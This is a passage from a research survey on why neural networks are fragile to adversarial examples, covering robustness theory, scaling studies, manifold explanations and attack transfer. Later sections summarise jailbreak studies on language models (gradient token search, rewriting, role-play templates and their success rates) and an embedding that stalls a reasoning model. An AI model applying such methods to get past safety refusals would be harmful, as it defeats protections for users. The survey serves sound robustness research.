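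### Feature compression

A theory with a similar name identifies a different problem. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a network with the best possible classifier for the same task and shows that the network can have as little as about 1/√d of that classifier's robustness, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1.8%.

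In their main example, each input is a sum of d random vectors, each with a plus or minus sign. The sign of the last vector determines the class. Each vector has length about √d, so inputs from different classes are far apart, and a classifier that picks the class of the nearest known example withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d.

If a linear network outputs exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other, its output cannot depend on the first d − 1 signs, so its weights must be perpendicular to the first d − 1 vectors. In d dimensions, this leaves only one direction for the weights. The last vector is about √d long, but its component along this direction typically has a length of about 1. The network responds only to that component, so an attacker doesn't have to reverse anything else, however large d is.

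Gao and colleagues extend the idea to non-linear networks. Suppose the nearest example of another class lies at a distance L, at an angle θ to the network's gradient. If the gradient stays about equally steep, an attacker who follows it can change the output as much as moving to that example would, but over a distance of only about L cos θ. At an angle of 80°, that is 17% of L. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, where the network's most sensitive direction also differs from the direction that separates the classes.

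Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so they interfere with each other. Under feature compression, it uses too little of the evidence that separates the classes, even if it has plenty of dimensions. For example, the linear networks that Gao and colleagues trained had 3,000 hidden neurons for inputs of about a dozen numbers. The remedy for superposition is therefore to represent fewer features or arrange them better, while the remedy for feature compression is to use more of the input. Gao and colleagues also suggest that a non-robust feature may be only part of a robust one, in which case removing it from the training data could do harm.

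Their experiments only partly support the theory. In ten linear networks with 12 inputs and perfect training accuracy, they measured the cosine between the direction the network used and the vector that determined the class. In nine networks the cosine was close to the predicted value (for example, 0.17 against a prediction of 0.15), but in the tenth it was 0.78 against a prediction of 0.07. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee the fragile solution, because a network can classify every training example correctly without outputting exactly +1 or −1. A two-page version of the work has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

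For real images, the best possible classifier is unknown, so Gao and colleagues used half the distance between two images as a stand-in for its robustness. They erased part of the upper stroke from five handwritten 7s until a network read them as 1s. Attacks on the original 7s had to change them by 25% to 82% of half the distance to the erased versions, so some of the digits were not especially fragile by this standard. For four ImageNet photographs of English springer spaniels, a change of only about 6% to 7% of half the distance to the nearest hound photograph was enough to make the network answer "Afghan hound". The formula had predicted between 3% and 8%. But the halfway point between two photographs is an image of both dogs superimposed, and there is no reason to think the best classifier would change its answer exactly there.

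## Whether more parameters make a network more or less fragile

Extra parameters can let a network fit noisy data without becoming fragile. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. However, a network can have enough parameters for a smooth fit and still not learn one. A network with far more parameters than training examples can fit almost anything, including noise, and fitting noise made both Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier and Nakkiran's deep network fragile.

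### The universal law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant L of a model is the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in its domain. Suppose a model outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and its prediction is the sign of the output. If L = 1, an attacker has to move an input by at least 1 to bring the output from +1 to 0. If L = 10, a distance of 0.1 may be enough. A small L therefore guarantees some robustness.

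The law applies to data with noisy labels, where even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of σ². A model whose training error is lower than σ² must have memorised some of the noise. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n independent examples of d numbers each, and its training error is σ² − ε. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order

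$$L \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. It makes no difference how the model was trained. By the classical rule, fitting n examples takes about n parameters. For L to stay near 1, the model needs about nd.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Without the constants and the factor ε/σ, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is about 55 with 50,000 parameters, 10 with 1.5 million and 1 with 154 million.

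### Why smoothness costs a factor of d

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1 and the model must be one of N functions with Lipschitz constants of at most L.

1. Choose one of the functions before looking at the data. Isoperimetry implies that its outputs on random inputs cluster tightly around their mean. The mean can't be close to both +1 and −1, so the function takes at least one of these values with a probability of only about e^(−d/L²).
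2. About half of the n labels require that rare value. The chance that the function fits all of them is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A fit is very unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L².
4. A network has infinitely many possible parameter settings, but nearby settings give almost the same function. Rounding the p parameters to a fine grid leaves a finite number of functions, with log N roughly proportional to p. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

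The last step fails if parameters can be extremely large, and Bubeck and Sellke show that networks with three or more layers can then violate the law.

The number of parameters the law requires can't be much more than nd, because a simple model can fit the training data smoothly with about that many. The model stores each training input and surrounds it with a smooth bump whose height is the label, which takes d + 1 numbers per example. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that no bump reaches another training point. But the model outputs zero for almost every new input, so a smooth fit to the training data can still be useless as a classifier.

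The law covers only models whose training error is below the noise level, so it doesn't apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise. It still applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one, which improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor.

### The estimate for MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST's 60,000 digits. At around 200,000 parameters, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10%, no better than guessing, to roughly 90%. At around 3 million, it was roughly 95%.

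An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke therefore used an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts the predicted minimum, nd, between about 10⁶ and 10⁷ parameters. The classical rule of one parameter per example gives only 60,000. The law's prediction is closer to the experimental result, although the networks with 200,000 parameters already did well with fewer than that minimum.

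Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. They guess both the effective dimension and the noise level, using the few per cent of digits that good models still get wrong for the latter. The law also concerns the fit to training data and ℓ2 distances, while Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on test digits under ℓ∞ attacks. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests that a robust network would need at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than robust ImageNet networks had in 2021. Bubeck and Sellke raise the possibility that good robust models for ImageNet didn't exist yet simply because networks were too small.

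Even if that is right, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The law sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, and a model with more than nd parameters can be far above it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites an example from Bombari and colleagues, who studied random-features models, in which only the last layer learns and the earlier weights stay random. By their measure, these models remained fragile at every size, while a linearised network with a suitable activation function met the law once it had about nd parameters.

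### Doubts about isoperimetry, and the extensions of 2026

Real images may not be as concentrated as isoperimetry requires. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped this assumption and allowed any distribution of inputs of bounded size. The minimum Lipschitz constant then falls to the order of √(n/p), so a smooth fit might need only about n parameters. They point out that a network with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, although nd is about 154 million. This example doesn't rule out Bubeck and Sellke's law, which would also require only about a million parameters if the data had an effective dimension of 20.

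Wu and colleagues also proved a minimum of order n^(1/d), which no number of parameters can reduce. Adding examples to a limited space puts them closer together, and if close neighbours have different noisy labels, the model has to change steeply between them. They conclude that very large data sets can harm robustness. But the minimum grows extremely slowly, since even with d = 15, doubling it takes 32,768 times as many examples. It also applies only to models that memorise label noise, so it doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, who found that classifying new inputs robustly takes more data.

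Peter shows that the original rate of √(nd/p) holds under several weaker assumptions. The outputs of a smooth function may be less tightly concentrated than isoperimetry requires, if the number of parameters isn't too large compared with n. The examples may also depend on one another, like successive states of a Markov chain. For data from a mixture of sources, the result can use the sources' average concentration instead of the worst source's. Peter also reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved the law for two-layer networks with weights of any size, up to a logarithmic factor. These results suggest that the law isn't just a product of idealised data, but they still give only a minimum.

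Another open question was what the law implies for new inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, considered a model with training error R and an attacker who can move each input by up to ρ. The training error under attack is then at most

$$\left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2$$

while the error on new inputs is at least σ², with or without an attack. For example, if σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the error under attack is at most 0.0225 on the training data but at least 0.04 on new inputs. A smooth model that has memorised noise can therefore seem more robust in training than it really is.

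### Why training may choose a fragile fit

When many different parameter settings fit the data, the training algorithm still tends towards some of them rather than others. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias. In a two-layer ReLU network with a standard classification loss, long training moves the weights towards a solution of this problem, or at least a point that meets the usual conditions for one:

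$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i F(x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every training example}$$

Training favours small weights that still classify every training example correctly by a clear margin. In a linear classifier, this puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the training data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that in a two-layer network it can put the boundary close to the data instead.

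Their simplest example has d training inputs, each with a single non-zero coordinate of size √d in a different position. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks with one hidden neuron per example both fit this data perfectly:

- **Robust network:** Neuron i has weights 2xᵢ/d and a bias of −1. Before the ReLU, its value is 1 for its own example and −1 for every other, so it stays firmly off for the others.
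- **Fragile network:** Neuron i has weights xᵢ/d and no bias. Its value is 1 for its own example and exactly 0 for every other, so the slightest push can switch it on.

Training favours the fragile network because its weights are smaller. An attacker can fool it on a positive example by adding a small amount of every negative example. Each of the d/2 negative neurons then contributes −4/d, for a total of −2, so the output falls from +1 to −1. The perturbation is 2√2 long, or about 2.8, for any d. If d = 10,000, the inputs have length 100, and no perturbation shorter than 50 can change the robust network's answer.

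The robust and fragile networks both have about d² weights, which is the nd that Bubeck and Sellke's law requires, since n = d here. Enough parameters therefore make a robust fit possible but don't guarantee that training will produce one.

Vardi and colleagues proved that two-layer networks of any width have this weakness if the training inputs are few enough and nearly perpendicular to one another. The limit of 55 CIFAR-10 images mentioned earlier comes from this theorem. The harmful direction is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. It works for every training example and for every network that training might produce from the same data, which is another possible explanation of why attacks transfer between networks.

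In experiments with random inputs and labels, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly changed the perturbation needed to fool the network. The weakness also persisted with many more examples than the theorem allows. With up to d^1.5 examples, one short perturbation, added or subtracted according to the label, changed the answer on at least 92% of the training inputs. But training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much longer than usual, and the attacks were tested only on training inputs.

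*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) addresses part of this gap for data that form well-separated clusters. On such data, training finds two-layer networks that classify new inputs well but are fragile, even though robust networks exist. Neither theorem covers deep networks or adversarial training, which changes the loss to penalize fragile networks.

### Scaling studies of image classifiers

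Larger networks have mostly been more robust in tests of real image classifiers. Earlier studies disagreed about networks with more parameters than training examples, and *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) attributes the disagreement to a failure to check that the attacks worked. Its own experiments included this check, and larger networks were more robust. In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a tenfold increase in model size reduced attack success by about 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in training data reduced it by about 3.2%. Some models trained on carefully selected images were still more robust than others trained on far more images.

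The networks with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are adversarially trained and often very large. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that the record rose from 44%, for Mądry and colleagues' network, to 71% six years later.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much of such progress more scale could bring. They adversarially trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with a formula. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

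$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. More parameters reduce only the first term. With good synthetic images, the best use of extra compute was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training data. It had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same training compute, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%. A larger run then produced the current RobustBench leader, with 73.71%.

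Their formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited compute. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024.

Part of the limit may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the attack had turned it into a convincing picture of something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%. They also estimated that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, assuming that people would correctly classify every image that the network did. This estimate is close to the predicted limit, but it is rough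 because the only human judges were the three team members.

### Language models of different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models are also harder to fool. They turned ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into classifiers for six tasks, and also tested Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their main attack uses gradients to search for ten tokens that make the classifier err when added to the end of the text. For tasks that didn't guarantee that the added tokens would leave the correct answer unchanged, they checked samples by hand.

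In the IMDB task, the model decides whether a film review is favourable. The attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. In the Spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. The largest models also had no advantage on the task of judging which of two words was longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on Spam.

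Differences in ordinary accuracy don't seem to explain this. The largest Pythia model was about 9 percentage points more accurate than the smallest on clean IMDB reviews and only 1 point more accurate on clean emails, which might suggest that robustness improves where accuracy does. But accuracy also rose by 8 points on the word-length task, where robustness didn't improve.

Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute in total. Those that started out more robust kept their advantage but didn't increase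 it.

Size did help the defence carry over to a slightly different attack. After training on attacks that added tokens at the end of the text, larger models resisted tokens inserted 90% of the way through better than smaller ones did. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning.

On the Spam task, Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate as the defender used more compute for adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep the same success rate, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. For the same amount of defence compute, however, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues, defending a large enough model could eventually take less compute than attacking it, though this extrapolates from one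 task and one kind of defence. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage against a kind of attack not used in training.

The compute an attack needs also depends on its method. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They tested three methods on Qwen2.5 chat models: the gradient-guided token search, a second language model that repeatedly rewrites the request, and ready-made templates such as role-play instructions. The table gives the average compute, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

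| Model size | Token search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed for the token search rose twentyfold, while the compute needed for the templates rose only 2.8-fold. Much of the twentyfold rise comes from running a larger model, not from greater resistance. The search runs the target model on 128 candidate texts at every step, so each step takes almost 14 times as much compute on a model 14 times larger. The success rates are better evidence that size helped, but they fell substantially only for the token search, and an attacker can use templates instead.

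Among models of the same size, training made a larger difference. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 at four stages of its training. Before any training to follow instructions, every attack succeeded on every request within ten steps. After training on example conversations, the token search succeeded on 31% of requests and the templates on 50%. Two later stages, meant to improve the model's answers, raised the token search's success rate to 54% and the templates' to 90%.

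## Evidence that separates the explanations

Explanations of adversarial examples make different predictions about whether attacks follow the directions in which natural data vary, when an attack on one network should also fool another, and whether people should have the same weakness. Network size is less useful for separating the explanations, because larger networks are often harder to fool and most of the explanations are consistent with that.

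### Whether attacks leave the data behind

A 28-by-28 picture of a printed letter consists of 784 numbers but can vary in only a few ways, such as its font, angle and size. Gradually changing the angle and size moves the picture along a curved surface, called the data manifold, in the 784-dimensional space of all possible pictures. An on-manifold attack turns one ordinary picture of a letter into another, while an off-manifold attack produces a picture that no choice of font, angle and size could give.

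Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary lies close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary, so attacks should leave the data manifold. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem concerns errors on the sphere that the data occupy, so the attacks it predicts stay on the manifold. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that attacks alter predictive patterns, a perturbation should change something that varies between natural images, because a quantity that is the same in all of them can't help predict the label.

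Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, sizes and rotations. They attacked convolutional networks with PGD. For each attacked picture, they then searched for the closest picture that the same letter and font could produce. This was almost always the original, which means that the attack had moved at nearly a right angle to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they estimated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

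The right angle between the attacks and the data manifold is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any change made without regard to the data would also point mostly off the manifold. For a fixed letter and font, only six numbers vary in this dataset, so a random direction in 784 dimensions would typically have only about 9% of its length along the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues also attacked the networks by changing the letter's position, angle and size instead of its pixels. These on-manifold attacks could succeed, but they were much harder to find. When the researchers increased the training images from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the ordinary test error, while the success rate of PGD barely changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes, of the kind a large enough test set would reveal. Gilmer and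 colleagues' theorem is about mistakes like these, so it doesn't directly explain the pictures PGD finds, most of which the source of the data would never produce.

The same experiments also provide evidence on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. With 1.5 to 2 times as much training data, adversarial training reached the same clean accuracy as ordinary training. At least for printed letters, this fits Schmidt and colleagues' view that robustness takes more data better than Tsipras and colleagues' view that robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict.

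### The dimpled-manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a reason why training would make off-manifold attacks easy. The training images can be pictured as red and blue dots on a sheet of paper that floats horizontally in the middle of a box. When Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network on data like this, the decision boundary lay almost flat against the paper, passing just below the red dots and just above the blue ones, instead of separating the colours with vertical walls. An attacker can then change the network's answer by moving a dot slightly up or down, off the paper that contains every real image.

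Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the clinging phase, the boundary quickly moves close to the manifold. In the slower dimpling phase, it develops shallow dents that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dents are enough if the network's output changes steeply at right angles to the manifold, and they are easier to learn than sharp walls between neighbouring images. The model also suggests another explanation for the relabelling experiment, in which a network learned real classes from attacked images with wrong labels. The attacked images lie just across the first network's boundary, and Shamir and colleagues argue that fitting their new labels puts the second network's boundary in nearly the same place.

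For real images, the researchers estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They ran PGD without restrictions, with every step confined to the manifold, and with every step perpendicular to it. The perpendicular attacks had to move the image only 1% to 3% farther than the unrestricted ones did, while the on-manifold attacks had to move it about four to six times as far.

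| Images | Share of the attack's length along the manifold | Same share for a random direction | On-manifold distance, relative to unrestricted | Ratio expected from the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27% | 14% | 364% | 368% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18% | 20% | 623% | 559% |
| ImageNet | 18% | 15% | 570% | 550% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the classifier is nearly linear around the image and the attack follows the gradient. The on-manifold distance is then the unrestricted distance divided by the share in the first column. The measured distances are close to this prediction, so they add little information beyond the first column, and the values there are close to those for random directions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the attacks were less perpendicular to the manifold than random directions would be. The results confirm that attacks mostly leave the manifold,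 but they don't show that training makes networks especially vulnerable off the manifold.

The manifold estimate was also imprecise. The autoencoder's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 from the originals in ℓ2 distance, while a successful attack moved an image only about 0.3. The evidence for the clinging phase on CIFAR-10 is also limited. The boundary moved closer to the test images in the first few rounds of training, but it was already close before training began, as the random-network theorems would suggest.

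Shamir and colleagues say that adversarial training deepens the dents in the boundary, forcing it to turn more sharply. Paiton and colleagues measured flatter boundaries after adversarial training, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, although a boundary could be flat at the points they measured and bend sharply elsewhere.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* raises another objection, that leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation because Stutz and colleagues found successful attacks that stay on the manifold. The paper attributes adversarial examples to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, images classified with over 90% confidence varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions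 fell as robustness rose, to about 250 for the most robust.

This correlation may be partly built into the method. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and gradient steps then change it until the network is confident. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the final images are still almost entirely noise and vary in nearly every dimension. A high dimension estimate may therefore be another measurement of fragility rather than its cause.

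### Directions that training never reaches

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that weakness to off-manifold changes can arise without the decision boundary clinging to the data. They studied data that lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane within a larger space. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. The output therefore still responds to perpendicular changes, which no training input contains.

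Suppose the inputs have d numbers, the data leave ℓ dimensions unused, and k of the m hidden neurons are active on an input x in the subspace. With standard starting weights, the gradient perpendicular to the subspace very probably has a length of at least

$$\left\|\nabla_{\perp} F(x)\right\| \geq \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the neurons are active and the data leave 90% of the dimensions unused, this is about 0.47 for any d. The norm of a typical image grows with d, while the outputs for the inputs nearest the boundary grow very slowly, so the perturbation needed to cross the boundary becomes small relative to the image.

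A steep gradient doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the slope might soon change. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved that a single direction can change the answer for any input in the subspace, though the distance depends on the input. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which limits the network to eight hidden neurons for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers. Real images also don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. On CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, and because of the remaining variance, training still changes the other weights a little.

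If this mechanism is right, networks should be harder to fool when training starts with smaller weights or includes a penalty that shrinks them. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Unrestricted attacks and attacks outside the subspace had to be larger to fool the network, while the size of attacks within it hardly changed. This is better causal evidence than the angles in the dimpled-manifold experiments, because they changed the proposed cause and the expected weakness shrank.

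It also makes the random-network theorems relevant after training, because some of the random weights remain. But like those theorems, it can't explain transfer, because the harmful direction depends on each network's own starting weights. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, the harmful direction comes from the training inputs, so it lies within the data's subspace. Both mechanisms could operate in one network, but only Vardi and colleagues' mechanism predicts transfer.

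### How much of the weakness networks share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, constructed sets of mutually perpendicular directions that fool one network on MNIST digits, to measure how many such directions there are and how many also fool a second network with a different architecture. A perturbation raises the loss in proportion to its component along the gradient. If an attack succeeds only when this component is at least a fraction α of the perturbation's length, at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can work, or 25 for α = 0.2.

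| Networks | One-step attacks that transferred | Directions that fooled the first network | Directions that also fooled the second | Random mixtures that fooled the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 | 63% |

The direction counts are averages per digit. If the two networks had unrelated weaknesses, random mixtures of the first network's directions would act on the second like random noise, which rarely fools a network. Untrained weights therefore can't explain these results. But the perturbations were large, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the convolutional networks shared far fewer directions than the fully connected ones.

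Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models were. In the direction of an attack, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit, and an ordinary second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. The gap was 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. An attack of length 5 easily crosses both boundaries, so it can transfer even if the networks aren't identical.

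Some of this similarity comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues moved images of 3s towards the average 7 and images of 7s towards the average 3, by a distance of 4, without using any model. People could still read the digits, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

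They then built a case in which attacks don't transfer between two fragile models. They marked two central pixels in each image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear classifier can't use this mark, but a quadratic one, which can multiply pixels together, can rely on it completely. Flipping the sign of the two marked pixels fooled the quadratic classifier but not the linear one, and attacks on the linear classifier didn't fool the quadratic one. Without the marks, over 60% of attacks had transferred between the two. For attacks to transfer, then, the models must be fragile and also depend on similar patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, or represent them in similar arrangements, as Stevinson and colleagues found when they controlled superposition.

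More recent measurements are consistent with shared directions but don't settle how common they are. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 transfer attacks on each of three CIFAR-10 images and found some evidence that attacks made with adversarially trained networks lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but three images are too few to generalise from. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of the boundary much more than the architecture did. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer more readily between architectures than between training methods. However, two boundaries can be the same distance from an image in unrelated directions.

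Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between networks is the main open problem for the dimpled-manifold model, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will help explain it. A shared manifold isn't enough, because two networks could be weak in quite different directions perpendicular to it. They represented the CIFAR-10 manifold with 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 perpendicular ones.

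### Whether people respond to the same perturbations

If attacks change patterns that really predict what an image shows, people might respond to some of them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. The researchers made the perturbations with ten networks at once, because attacks that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. They also added a layer to each network that blurred the edges of the picture more than the centre, as the eye does.

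Participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. With so little time, people make mistakes even on clean pictures, so a small influence is easier to detect. Each pixel value changed by 32 on the 0–255 scale, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. Participants could notice the perturbation, but someone with unlimited time would still recognise the animal.

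Elsayed and colleagues included two controls. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which damages the picture about as much but removes most of the perturbation's effect as an attack. In the other, neither answer was correct, so a participant choosing between cat and dog might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". If the perturbation affects the choice here, it must do more than make the picture harder to see. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples that transfer strongly between networks also influence people who see them briefly.

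Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, likewise found that adversarial changes to images influence people. All seven researchers from the earlier study also worked on this one, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

Other experiments tested whether people can tell what label a machine gave to an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they often can, even for pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this and attributes much of the agreement to participants guessing from colour and other superficial cues when they had only a few labels to choose from. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. People can also guess a machine's label without making its mistake themselves, so these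 experiments are weaker evidence of a shared weakness than those by Elsayed and colleagues.

Small effects on people neither support nor refute the impossibility theorems. People make mistakes, so if natural images are concentrated enough, the theorems imply that most images lie close to one that a person would misjudge. Refuting this would require showing that no such image exists within the predicted distance. The experiments couldn't show this because they tried only perturbations computed from networks, since nobody can compute the input gradient of a person's vision. An influence on people doesn't confirm the theorems either, because people and networks might respond to the same faint patterns whatever the geometry of the data. People's choices between "cat" and "dog" also can't show whether natural images are localised enough to escape the theorems. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues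 tried to measure this localisation directly.

### Which explanations can be true together

Many of the explanations describe different parts of the same process. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, and fragile patterns explain why those changes help to predict labels. Fragile patterns are compatible with superposition, and Gorton and Lewis accept both. The explanations conflict only when someone offers one cause for every attack. For example, an attack that works through untrained weights needn't contain any predictive pattern, and an attack that transfers widely can't depend only on one network's random starting weights.

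| Explanation | Prediction | Results | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Small changes along the gradient add up | One-step attacks work, but near-linearity alone doesn't fix which directions networks share | All the others |
| Unavoidable errors in high dimensions | Any errors lie close to most natural inputs, for people too if the conditions hold | On-manifold errors exist, but most attacks leave the manifold; human studies don't test the conditions | All the others, as one source of errors |
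| Fragile predictive patterns | Attacks transfer between models that use the same patterns, and may influence people | Both occur, but attacks through untrained directions need another cause | Near-linearity, superposition |
| Superposition | Attacks transfer when networks arrange features alike | Confirmed in small networks; the manifold experiments don't test it | Near-linearity, fragile patterns |
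| Dimpled manifold | Attacks leave the manifold, and adversarial training deepens the dents | Attacks leave it about as much as random directions do, and boundaries become flatter | Near-linearity, boundary tilting |
| Untrained directions | Attacks leave the data's subspace and don't transfer | Smaller starting weights help in small networks, but many attacks transfer | Near-linearity; fragile patterns as a separate cause |

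## How attacks are found when the input is discrete text

PGD can shift a token's embedding, but an attacker who can submit only text has to turn the result into real tokens.

### Why rounding an embedding usually fails

A small shift rounds back to the original token, as in the earlier example with "funny". How large the shift must be depends on its direction. Suppose the token has the embedding e_a and the attacker adds a step δ along the gradient. Rounding gives a different token b only if the new point lies closer to e_b than to e_a. If D is the distance between the two embeddings and φ is the angle between the step and the line from e_a to e_b, this requires

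$$\|\delta\| > \frac{D}{2\cos\varphi}$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the lines from the current token to most others. If the angle φ between the gradient and the line from token a to token b has cos φ = 0.1, a step along the gradient must be more than five times the distance between the two tokens to round to b. If it does round to b, the actual change is e_b − e_a, and only a tenth of its length lies along the gradient, the direction the attacker chose.

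Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised a single embedding that, placed before a maths problem, keeps a reasoning model deliberating without giving an answer. When they fed the embedding directly into an 8-billion-parameter model, the model ran to the 4,000-token limit on all 50 test problems, compared with 2% of them without the embedding. Rounding the embedding to the nearest token returned the attack's loss to about its value before optimisation.

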